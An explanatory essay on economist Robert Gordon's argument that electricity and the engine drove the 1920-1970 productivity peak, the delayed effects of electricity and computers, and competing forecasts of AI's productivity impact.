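# Robert Gordon on the great inventions, their delayed effect on productivity, and AI

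## Gordon's three eras of American growth and the figures behind them

Robert J. Gordon, an American economist, argues that a cluster of late nineteenth-century inventions, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, gave the United States its fastest productivity growth, between 1920 and 1970. In his view, computers and the internet brought a smaller gain that lasted about a decade. He expects artificial intelligence to keep growth near its recent pace but not to restore the mid-century rate.

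Gordon studied at Harvard, took a doctorate at MIT under the growth theorist Robert Solow, and then taught at Northwestern University. Much of Gordon's early work concerned measurement, as Wellisz (2017) recounts in *Prophet of Pessimism*, a profile for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Gordon's 1990 book showed that standard measures of capital missed improvements in the quality of equipment. In 1995 Gordon joined the Boskin Commission, a panel of five economists that the Senate Finance Committee set up to examine the consumer price index. The panel concluded that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points. Measurement also matters to the case for the great inventions (Gordon's name for that late nineteenth-century cluster and what people built on it), which depends partly on what price indexes and GDP leave out.

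Gordon developed his case between 1999 and 2016. Economists in the 1990s mostly asked why productivity growth had slowed after about 1972. In a 1999 article, *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870*, Gordon pointed out that growth had also been slow in the late nineteenth century. He suggested that slow growth might be normal, and that economists needed to explain why growth sped up after 1913.

A surge in American productivity after 1995 soon challenged this view, and many commentators declared a "New Economy" on a par with the age of electricity. Gordon (2000), in *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure Up to the Great Inventions*, accepted that the surge was real and broke it down by sector. After adjusting for the business cycle, he found that innovation had sped up in the making of computers and other durable goods, but not in the other 88 percent of the private economy. By 2012 the surge had ended,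 and Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, made the broader claim that the rapid progress of the past 250 years might be a single episode in human history. Most of the 762 pages of his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, describe how Americans ate, traveled, worked and fell ill. When the economist Daniel Sichel focused on the future of technology in his review, Gordon (2016), in *Comments on Daniel Sichel’s Review Article*, replied that the book was mainly about the past.

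### Three revolutions and three sets of dates

Gordon sorts modern technology into three industrial revolutions. In the 2012 paper, the first lasted from 1750 to 1830 and consisted of steam engines, cotton spinning and early railroads. The second was based on inventions made between 1870 and 1900. The third began about 1960 with commercial computers and later brought the internet and mobile phones.

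The great inventions belong to the second of these revolutions. Gordon puts them in five groups: electricity and its offshoots; the internal combustion engine and everything that followed from it, up to the interstate highways; running water, indoor plumbing and central heating; the chemistry behind petroleum products, plastics and drugs; and communication and entertainment devices, such as the telephone, phonograph and radio. Electric light and a workable internal combustion engine appeared within three months of each other in late 1879.

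The boundaries shift slightly from work to work. The 2000 paper dates the great inventions to 1860–1900, while Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, an essay for the IMF, extends the second revolution to 1940, which brings in antibiotics and plastics. These differences matter less than the distinction between three date ranges that reviews of the book tend to conflate. For example, a review in Boston Review has the inventions arriving between 1870 and 1920, and Modica (2017), in *Productivity and progress*, a review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes a 70-year burst of innovation ending in 1940.

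The core inventions date from about 1870 to 1900. Gordon calls 1870 to 1970 the "special century" because of how much people's lives changed. Homes went from dark to lit, machines took over much of the heaviest labor, and life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72. Output per hour grew fastest from 1920 to 1970, several decades after the inventions, because vehicles and electric machinery took that long to spread.

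Gordon settled on 1920 as the dividing line fairly late. The 2012 paper treats 1891 to 1972 as one era with productivity growth of 2.3 percent a year. The 2016 book splits that era into thirty years at 1.50 percent and fifty at 2.82. Those two rates still average 2.3 percent over the eighty years, so the underlying data hardly changed. But the split reveals, awkwardly, that growth was slow in the very years when American cities were getting their wiring, cars and water pipes. In 2012 Gordon called the slow growth of 1906 to 1928 a puzzle and suspected the measurements.

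### Gains that could happen only once

Gordon thinks many of the improvements of the special century cannot be repeated because they had a natural end point. The most telling example in the 2012 paper is water. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water. City homes acquired running water and indoor plumbing between 1890 and 1930, which ended the carrying. Later inventions can still improve plumbing, but that labor has already been eliminated.

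Infant mortality followed the same pattern. It fell from 22 percent in 1890 to below 1 percent after 1950, so ending infant deaths entirely would now raise the survival rate by less than one percentage point. In *The End of Modern Economic Growth as We Know It*, a review of the book, Dormois (2017) reports that the improvement between 1880 and 1950 saved 188 lives per thousand births, compared with 21 between 1950 and 2010.

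Before 1830, people and freight moved no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. By 1958, passengers on a Boeing 707 were crossing the country at 550 miles an hour, and airliners today fly slightly slower to save fuel. Gordon also cites indoor temperature, which reached a steady 72 degrees year-round, and the country's shift from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban.

Some of these cases are stronger than others. A death rate cannot go below zero, and a country cannot be more than 100 percent urban. Aircraft speed has no comparable limit. The obstacle there is the price of fuel, which a cheaper source of energy could remove. Also, even if these particular gains are over, it doesn't follow that no others of their size will come. The Boston Review piece argues that one breakthrough in fusion power or gene therapy would upset all of Gordon's calculations. Gordon concedes part of this. In the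 2012 paper, he warns against predicting an end to innovation and lists famous pessimistic judgments that proved wrong, including an 1876 Western Union memo that dismissed the telephone.

Gordon illustrates the difference in size by offering audiences a choice. They can keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with access to Amazon, but give up everything invented since. Or they can keep every recent device but have to haul in their water and carry out their waste. Listeners usually laugh because the answer is so obvious. The choice effectively shows how much plumbing is worth, but it is a lopsided comparison of technological eras, because the first option includes the laptop and the internet as well as plumbing, while the second offers only a decade of newer gadgets.

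### Why GDP missed much of the early gain

Gordon holds that official GDP badly understates the gains of the special century. One reason is that GDP adds up market output, so a child who survives infancy or a woman who no longer carries water adds nothing to it directly. The other is that statisticians use price indexes to convert dollar spending into "real" output, and if an index overstates inflation, it understates growth by the same amount.

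The economist William Nordhaus, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, shows how this happens with lighting. Getting 800 lumens, about the output of a 60-watt bulb, for 50,000 hours costs about $350 with incandescent bulbs, including $300 for electricity, and $35 with an LED. The price of light has fallen by 90 percent, but the official index adds the LED as though a dollar still bought the same amount of light, so the tenfold gain is left out. The same thing happened when kerosene replaced earlier lamp oils and when the electric bulb replaced kerosene. The consumer price index also contained no car prices until the mid-1930s, although Americans had 26.7 million motor vehicles by 1929, a count Gordon gives in *Secular Stagnation on the Supply Side* (2015).

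The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated part of what GDP omits by putting a value on falling mortality and adding it to GDP per person. *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) reports that this triples the growth rate for both 1900 to 1929 and 1929 to 1950. Gordon thinks the errors shrank after 1970, because inventions affected a narrower part of life and statisticians got better at pricing changes in quality. If so, the true slowdown was worse than the measured one. The productivity figures that follow don't include Crafts's correction. The correction supports the claim about living standards, but because it raises growth before 1929 as well as after, it also makes the early decades of the special century look much less sluggish than output per hour does.

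### The accounting, era by era

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. It can rise because workers have more equipment, buildings and software for each hour they work, which economists call capital deepening. It can rise because workers have more education. The growth that neither of these explains is total factor productivity, or TFP, and economists often read it as a measure of innovation. Splitting growth up in this way is growth accounting, and it rests on an identity:

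labor productivity growth = (capital's share × growth of capital per hour) + education + TFP growth

In the 2000 paper, Gordon sets capital's share, its weight in production, at one-third, so 3 percent more capital per hour raises output per hour by about 1 percent. TFP is calculated as a remainder, not observed directly, so it includes the effects of new technology and better management, along with any errors in measuring the other terms.

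From 1920 to 1970, output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year and TFP by 1.89 percent, which leaves 0.93 points for capital deepening and education together. If education supplied 0.3 of those points, a figure chosen only for illustration, capital deepening would have supplied the other 0.63. That contribution is a third of the growth in capital per hour, so capital per hour would have grown by about 1.9 percent a year.

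The table repeats the subtraction for five periods. The TFP rates come from the 2016 book, as quoted by Dormois, and the rates for output per hour come from Gordon's papers of 2015 and 2016. Two entries are inferences. Gordon writes that education and capital deepening contributed about the same amount before 1920 as after, so the TFP rate for 1890 to 1920 is 1.50 minus roughly 0.93. The rate for output per hour from 1970 to 1994 comes from removing the two later decades from the known average of 1.62 percent for 1970 to 2014.

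| Period | Labor productivity (% a year) | TFP (% a year) | Capital deepening and education (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50 | about 0.6 (inferred) | about 0.9 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 1.89 | 0.93 |
| 1970–1994 | about 1.6 (inferred) | 0.57 | about 1.0 |
| 1994–2004 | 2.26 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| 2004–2014 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

All these rates cover the total economy, including government. Official releases usually cover the nonfarm business sector, where growth tends to be higher. For example, Gordon (2010), in *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, forecasts growth of 1.7 percent for the total economy and 2.05 percent for nonfarm business over the same twenty years.

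Differences of a percentage point or so in annual growth compound over time. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at 2.82 percent a year, but takes about 43 years at 1.62 percent. By the book's estimate, real GDP per person would have reached $97,000 instead of $50,600 if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace after 1970.

Faster TFP growth accounts for all of the 1920–1970 advantage in productivity growth. Output per hour grew 1.20 points a year more slowly between 1970 and 2014 than in the previous half-century, while TFP growth averaged about 0.64 percent a year, 1.25 points below its earlier rate. Capital deepening and education together therefore contributed slightly more after 1970 than before. In *The Current Growth Slowdown from the Perspective of the Special Century*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Gordon (2016) says that about 70 percent of all American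 TFP growth since 1890 occurred between 1920 and 1970.

In the decade after 1994, output per hour grew at four-fifths of its rate during the 1920–1970 peak, but TFP grew at only a little over half of its rate in that period. Investment and education therefore accounted for a larger share of the growth in output per hour than they had at the peak.

The evidence for a slowdown after 1970 is very strong. In The New York Review of Books, Nordhaus presented a second TFP series, built from other data, that shows the same drop, from about 1.7 percent a year before 1970 to 1.0 percent after. The evidence for a sharp jump around 1920 is weaker. In Nordhaus's series, TFP growth rises more smoothly from the early decades to the middle ones, without the great surge that Gordon finds in the Depression and the Second World War. Crafts and coauthors have also attributed some of the growth from 1941 to 1947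 to education instead of TFP, a revision that Gordon welcomed.

The last row of the table also needs a caution. Gordon and Sayed (2024) traced much of the slow productivity growth of the 2010s to the 2008–09 recession. Firms laid off more people than the fall in output required, which briefly raised output per hour, and then spent years rehiring, which held it down. Gordon and Sayed estimate that without this cycle, productivity would have grown by 1.9 percent a year in 2010–19 instead of 1.1 percent, and they conclude that worries about American stagnation went too far.

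Growth accounting also cannot identify what caused the remainder. Gordon attributes the 1920–1970 peak mainly to the great inventions, but says other forces contributed to its fastest stretch, from 1929 to 1950. In his account, unions and higher wages in the 1930s led firms to use more machinery, and firms learned better methods from war production while the number of machine tools in American industry doubled. Crafts doubts that explanation and points out that private research and highway building fell during the war. For the slowdown after 1970, Nordhaus blames higher energy prices, regulation, the shift from manufacturing to services and a shortage of fundamental inventions. The accounts show that something other than capital and schooling made mid-century growth exceptional. Gordon's view that it was chiefly electricity and engines needs support from evidence about the technologies themselves.

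Gordon also describes four "headwinds" that he expects to slow the growth of ordinary incomes: a plateau in education, an ageing population, rising inequality and public debt. His argument about the headwinds and his argument about inventions don't depend on each other.

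## Why electricity took decades to raise productivity, and whether computers followed the same path

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. Manufacturing productivity did not grow rapidly until after the First World War. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Economists were then puzzling over Robert Solow's remark that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered that people could have said the same in 1900 about the dynamo, or electric generator.

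### From the steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts all ran from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a room or the entire plant.

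Owners first put an electric motor where the engine had been and changed nothing else. In textile mills, one large motor could drive over a thousand looms through the old shafts. From the 1890s, some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which was called group drive. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even a 25 percent saving on coal lowered total cost by less than 1 percent.

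The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. With no shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the plant and put up lighter buildings. They could also extend a factory without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers who had adopted electric driving. Many had raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

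The table combines Devine's figures for the electric share of the power that drove factory machinery with two productivity indexes that he reproduces.

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

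By 1919 electricity drove more than half of factory capacity, yet output per hour had grown by little more than 1 percent a year since 1899. Over the next decade it grew by about 5.6 percent a year. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find the same break in manufacturing TFP, which grew 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than chance inventions in a few industries. In the 1990 article, David statistically linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity.

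Electricity took decades to raise productivity partly because the old factories still worked. Scrapping a serviceable plant to save a little coal made no sense, so unit drive had to wait for new plants, many of which firms built in the 1920s. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines around motors. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their product lines.

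Electricity was expensive at first. According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. Between those periods, utilities built large steam turbines and regional networks. In 1909 most factory motors ran on electricity generated on site, but by 1919 most ran on purchased power.

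David also argues on mathematical grounds that a cost-saving technology raises TFP growth most only after adoption passes the halfway mark, even though it may spread fastest at the beginning. American factories passed that mark in their adoption of electricity at about the time their productivity surged.

The labor market also changed in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Firms hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright think the productivity surge came from the combination of electric motors and these labor market changes, and that cheap power alone would not have produced it.

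### What made the middle of the century exceptional

Factory electrification explains productivity growth in the 1920s better than in the next forty years. Manufacturing TFP growth fell to just under 2 percent a year from 1929 to 1937, while Gordon's period of fast growth runs to 1970. Gordon therefore credits the higher wages of the 1930s and the lessons of war production, as well as the slow spread of electricity and engines, in his 2016 book's chapter on what he calls the "great leap forward". New Deal labor laws helped raise those wages and shortened the working week, which left workers less tired. David and Wright's evidence supports the idea that high wages push firms to modernize, but it dates this effect to a decade before the New Deal.

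The economic historian Alexander Field argues that the fastest technical progress of the century came between 1929 and 1941, mostly before the war could have contributed. He initially estimated that TFP outside farming grew 2.31 percent a year in that period. He later raised the estimate to 2.78 percent, arguing that high unemployment was still holding productivity down in 1941.

In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) re-estimated total factor productivity (TFP) growth across 38 industries for 1899 to 1941. Their most important change was to account for the rise in schooling within each occupation. Field relied on older figures that missed this rise, so he counted some growth from schooling as TFP growth. With this correction and a better measure of capital, they estimate that TFP in the private economy grew by 1.86 percent a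 year from 1929 to 1941, below the official rates of 1.98 percent for 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 percent for 1960 to 1973.

Only Field's full adjustment for unemployment would put the 1930s back in first place. Bakker and colleagues reject that adjustment because wages and prices were rising quickly in 1941, a sign that the economy had little slack left. The gap between 1.86 and 1.98 is small enough that the ranking could change again. More importantly, both sides find rapid progress during the Depression, which makes it hard to credit the war with most of the mid-century gain. But the comparison leaves out 1941 to 1948, so it does not directly test Gordon's argument about war production.

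Bakker and colleagues also measured how much the great inventions contributed to TFP growth, which Gordon had never done. Industries based on these inventions added 0.27 percentage points a year from 1899 to 1909 and 0.84 points from 1929 to 1941. This tripling is good evidence for a delayed effect that extends well beyond factory motors.

But over the whole period, those industries supplied only about 38 percent of TFP growth. The three industries that contributed most were wholesale and retail trade, railroads and farming. Bakker and colleagues conclude that growth came mainly from how good the American economy was at replacing old methods with new ones, rather than from a handful of technologies.

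How much this damages Gordon's argument depends on which growth is credited to the great inventions. The 38 percent includes wholesale and retail trade, because Gordon treats the supermarket as a product of the car. Without trade, the share drops to 21 percent. But farmers used tractors, and fertilizer makers used vast amounts of electricity, so some of the growth in "other" industries also came from the great inventions. When Bakker and colleagues allowed for such spillovers, the share for the 1930s rose to as much as 55 percent, which still leaves nearly half of the growth to other causes. They consider the methods for estimating spillovers shaky.

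They also compare the great inventions with computers, and the result should trouble Gordon more than it has. From 1974 to 2012, industries producing information technology added 0.43 points a year to TFP growth, close to the 0.49 points that the great inventions added from 1899 to 1941. The earlier period ends before most of Gordon's best half-century, so the 0.49 figure probably understates what those inventions eventually contributed. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the early twentieth century's advantage came from progress in the rest of the economy. Information technology accounted for 54 percent of TFP growth from 1974 to 2012 because other industries contributed so little.

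### The computer revival and its end

By the late 1980s, computers had spread through American business about as far as electricity had spread through factories around 1900. David measures the spread of computers by their share of the services firms get from all their equipment, which rose from 0.56 percent in 1979 to 13.8 percent in 1990. If computers had followed the same timetable as electricity, faster productivity growth might have come around 2010. Instead, it began in about 1995 and had ended by about 2004.

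Fernald (2016), in *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth*, shows that the financial crisis did not end the revival. GDP per hour grew by 2.51 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 0.87 percent a year from 2004 to 2007, before the recession began. This limits how much of the slowdown Gordon and Sayed can attribute to the layoffs and rehiring that followed. Fernald thinks businesses had already made the easiest gains from reorganizing around information technology, so growth returned to its normal modest pace.

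Gordon gives a similar explanation, with more detail about workplaces. Offices had already replaced typewriters and paper files with personal computers and search engines, and shops had installed barcode scanners and electronic payment. A business can make each of these changes only once. In 2012, he wrote that "the era of computers replacing human labor was largely over" and that electronic commerce was mostly complete by 2005. The smaller devices that followed did more for entertainment and communication than for work.

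The Moscow Times' *Rumors of the End of US Growth Exaggerated* (2013), a commentary on this passage, correctly objected that electronic commerce was far from finished. Online shopping kept growing for years. But Gordon's claim is about the growth rate of productivity, and a technology can keep spreading without raising that rate again.

Computers also kept improving. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that information technology still contributed significantly to productivity growth after 2004, though less than in the previous decade. Semiconductors were still improving quickly. In slides on this research, Sichel estimates that chip prices, adjusted for quality, were falling by about 30 percent a year, while the official producer price index showed almost no decline. He attributes 0.29 percentage points of annual TFP growth from 2004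 to 2012 to information technology and 0.05 points to everything else. So the weakness lay mainly outside the technology industries, in how other businesses used the technology they bought.

### A second wave, or a hidden one

The economist Chad Syverson thinks other businesses may need more time. His paper *Will History Repeat Itself?* (2013) compares labor productivity in the age of electricity and engines with labor productivity in the age of computers. Both ages began with about 25 years of slow growth, followed by a decade of fast growth, from 1915 to 1924 in the first and from 1995 to 2004 in the second. Growth then slowed again in both. In the earlier age it recovered after 1932, so a slowdown after a first burst does not show that a technology is exhausted.

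This is a fair objection to treating 2004 as a final date, but it does not establish that a second burst is likely. Gordon already allows computers a long delay, since thirty-five years passed between his starting date of 1960 and the revival. His account of the 1930s also includes causes with no obvious counterpart after 2004, such as the New Deal's effect on wages and the continued spread of motor vehicles, a separate great invention. The recovery after 1932 also began at the bottom of the Depression, when productivity had room to rebound as idle factory capacity came back into use.

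Another argument is that the gains may already exist but do not yet appear in the figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Writing for the Economic Innovation Group in 2026, Syverson explains that a firm cannot benefit much from a major new technology until it has retrained its staff and redesigned its procedures. Statisticians count a new office building as output, but they mostly miss this work, even though it also produces something of lasting value.

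Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and the firm assigns ten of them to reorganize its work around new software. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although the ten workers have created a valuable asset. If the reorganized firm later produces 115 units with 100 workers, the whole jump from 90 to 115 counts as a productivity gain in the official figures, even though some of it is the return on the earlier, uncounted investment. So measured productivity is too low at first and too high afterward.

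Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimated that counting such investment in computer hardware and software would put American TFP 15.9 percent above its official level at the end of 2017. Syverson adds that the period of understatement can last well over a decade. The correction is large, but it applies to the level of TFP, so it helps explain the slowdown only if the gap widened faster after 2004 than during the revival, when firms were also reorganizing around computers. If the 15.9 percent had built up evenly over forty years, it would add less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth both before and after 2004.

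### Whether free digital services fill the gap

While the J-curve concerns investment inside firms, a more popular explanation of the slowdown is that GDP misses what consumers gain from free search engines, maps and social networks. Gordon cannot dismiss this in principle, because his own case for running water depends on benefits that GDP leaves out. But he thinks official statistics missed more in the age of the great inventions than they do now.

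Syverson is open to a second wave of productivity growth, but he rejects mismeasurement as an explanation for the slowdown. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), he calculates how much output the statistics would have to be missing. Labor productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Had the faster rate continued, GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per American.

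Earlier that year, Syverson had estimated the loss from the productivity slowdown at $2.7 trillion. Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016) reports that, to make up this loss, the benefit consumers get from information technology beyond what they pay for it would have to be five times as high as measured. In the 2017 article that grew out of this work, Syverson found that even the largest existing estimate of the value of free internet services covered less than a third of the gap. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how heavily they used or produced digital technology.

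David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf reached the same conclusion in 2016 by correcting the official statistics. Price indexes understate improvements in computer hardware, but they also did so before 2004, when the United States made more of that hardware at home. Correcting the error therefore raises growth more before 2004 than after, which makes the slowdown in labor productivity larger. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf accept that free services make leisure more valuable, but they find the gain too small to offset the loss from slower growth in the market economy.

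Together these studies are strong evidence that the slowdown was real. That doesn't necessarily mean Gordon was right that computers had already delivered most of their productivity gains. A slowdown could also be expected if businesses were still partway through a long reorganization.

### How long a lag lasts

The history of electricity supports the claim that a major technology can take decades to raise productivity, but it is a poor guide to how many decades, because the count depends heavily on the starting date. The productivity surge that began in 1919 came 36 years after the first factory motor in 1883. For computers, the revival came 35 years after Gordon's starting date of 1960, but only 24 years after the microprocessor appeared in about 1971.

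The delay also varied by country. David and Wright report that Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and that by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. It could copy a system already developed elsewhere. Yet British manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. In Japan, where many small workshops went straight from hand tools to electric motors, growth peaked at 4.3 percent a year in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that the First World War delayed the American surge and so made it sharper. Both the delay and the payoff thus depended on wages, schools, power companies and wars.

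In the 2000 paper, David defends the comparison between dynamos and computers as a reason not to give up on computers too soon. He also warns that close numerical matches between the two are probably coincidences and that a productivity surge is not guaranteed.

Later data partly test Syverson's parallel. The electrical slowdown lasted about eight years, so if computers had followed the same schedule, productivity growth would have accelerated a second time around 2012. But by Syverson's later figures, labor productivity grew only about 1.5 percent a year through the 2010s.

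## Gordon's case against an AI growth surge, and the replies

Gordon's forecast about AI follows from his view of computers. If businesses had made most of their digital gains by 2004, then AI is a late improvement to a mature technology, and productivity should rise only gradually as firms adopt it.

### Gordon's statements from 2016 to 2025

Gordon (2016), in *The end of economic growth*, an extract from that year's book, called the likely effect of driverless cars and small robots "a matter for debate". He was firmer in arguing that the "techno-optimists", who expected rapid advances in AI to bring much faster growth, ignored the slow productivity growth of the previous decade. In the book, he was equally doubtful about 3-D printing. MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) found this skepticism often unjustified, even arbitrary. It quoted the economist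 Tyler Cowen, who had himself written a book about stagnation. Cowen nevertheless thought big advances in AI might come within 15 to 20 years, and asked how anyone could know they wouldn't.

Gordon set out his reasons most fully two years later in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), where he considered the same four technologies over the next 25 years. He argued that 3-D printing suits small batches, such as dental crowns, but not the production of 17 million vehicles a year, and that a self-driving delivery truck still needs someone to carry the parcel to the porch. Factories had used robots since 1961, yet Gordon saw none in the shops, restaurants and hospitals he visited. In a 2015 contest sponsored by the Pentagon, the winning robot took 45 minutes to do chores that a person could finish in ten at most. Gordon called AI "nothing new", citing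 telephone menus that recognize speech and Amazon's book recommendations, and expected it to keep replacing jobs at the same steady pace.

By March 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, Gordon's view had hardly changed. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*. He expected AI to raise productivity, but less than electricity or computers had, and doubted that it could automate enough work to matter much for the whole economy. He considered smartphones and apps minor compared with the change from horses to trucks or from trains to airplanes. He added that he would be happy if AI surprised him. He does not appear to have commented publicly on AI since then.

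Some of Gordon's 2018 premises are now out of date. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, although his point about unloading the truck still holds. His description of AI is the most dated. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues describe AI agents that find faults in software, run tests and edit files without step-by-step instructions. A telephone menu is a poor guide to what such systems can do. Gordon also argued that businesses were slow to turn new technology into higher output, and that premise has held up better.

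### How much of the economy AI affects

Economists often put Gordon's point about the share of work into a simple formula:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affects a tenth of the economy and cuts costs there by a fifth, the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same resources. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT used this kind of calculation to forecast the effect of AI over ten years, as did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

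| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could do or assist | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving on labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy affected, 4.6 percent for Acemoglu and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel. Multiplying the next two gives the saving on total costs, 14.4 percent for Acemoglu and 22.8 percent for Aghion and Bunel. Acemoglu's forecast is therefore 4.6 percent of 14.4 percent, or 0.66 percent.

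Most of the tenfold gap comes from the share of the economy affected. Adopting only Aghion and Bunel's cost savings would raise Acemoglu's forecast from 0.66 to about 1.0 percent, while adopting only their share of the economy affected would raise it to 4.3 percent. The forecasts differ most in the first row, the range of tasks that AI could do at all. This input is also the most likely to be out of date, because both forecasts came before much of the recent progress in AI agents. Gordon's 2025 remark also concerned the tasks that AI could automate at the time.

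Even under Aghion and Bunel's forecast, AI would not match the great inventions. They predict that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Added to the 0.40 percent annual growth of 2004–2014, that would bring growth to 1.08 percent, almost the same as during the computer revival and far below the 1.89 percent of 1920–1970.

A 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three coauthors describes the conditions for a larger productivity gain. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60 percent of the cases where those tasks come up, and productivity in those cases more than doubles. This would add 2.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth until 2030, more than the entire mid-century growth rate. In their middle scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and firms use it in 40 percent of cases, which would add only about 0.5 points a year.

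Acemoglu is still doubtful. In a June interview with Fortune (2026), he argued that studies of AI focus too much on easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. He thinks the gains optimists predict would effectively require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the J-curve, has a bet with Gordon on productivity growth in the 2020s. He agrees that a major technology raises productivity only after a delay, because firms must first learn how to use it. But he told Marketplace that AI should take much less time than the thirty years he says electricity took, since users need no specialized hardware or skills.

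His best evidence comes from a study of customer service agents, some of whom became as much as 34 percent more productive within months of getting an AI assistant. The average gain was about 14 percent, and the most experienced agents gained little. AI has also reached workers quickly. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which half of American workers had used it at work by the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared. Electricity spread more slowly, driving less than 5 percent of factory machinery in 1899, sixteen years after the first factory motor.

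But having tried AI is a much weaker measure of adoption than running a factory on electricity. In the same Gallup survey, only 13 percent of workers used AI every day. A Census Bureau survey in March 2026 found that about 17 percent of American firms used it. A McKinsey survey found that 88 percent did, but it mostly covered large companies.

Easy adoption also isn't enough to raise productivity, as factory owners found when they installed electric motors and changed nothing else. The law firm Wilson Sonsini may be at a similar stage. It built an AI tool to help review standard contracts for cloud services, but a lawyer still checks and finishes each one. The firm's chief innovation officer compared the tool to a new employee, who slows everyone down at first.

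Brynjolfsson's point about hardware is only half right. Firms can rent AI over the internet, just as factories in the 1910s began to buy power from utilities instead of generating their own. Renting makes adoption easier, but somebody still has to build the computing capacity. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report a steep rise in data center investment and higher prices for parts such as memory chips. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity appears small so far. These findings are consistent with both the kind of delay Brynjolfsson describes and Gordon's view.

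### Whether AI can speed up invention

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who won the Nobel Prize in 2025, is Gordon's colleague at Northwestern and a longtime opponent in this debate. Gordon is often summarized as saying that inventors have picked the low-hanging fruit, and Mokyr answers that science keeps building taller ladders. He argues that new inventions often combine existing ideas, so tools that make knowledge easier to find also make invention easier. On Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* podcast in November 2026, he named Gordon among those who think people will eventually run out of ideas, and said the historical record contains no evidence for it.

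Gordon had already rejected that description of his view in the 2018 paper, where he wrote that he didn't believe everything important had been invented. He questioned how much new inventions raise productivity. American patents rose by 27.9 percent between 2006 and 2016, faster than in earlier decades, while productivity growth slowed.

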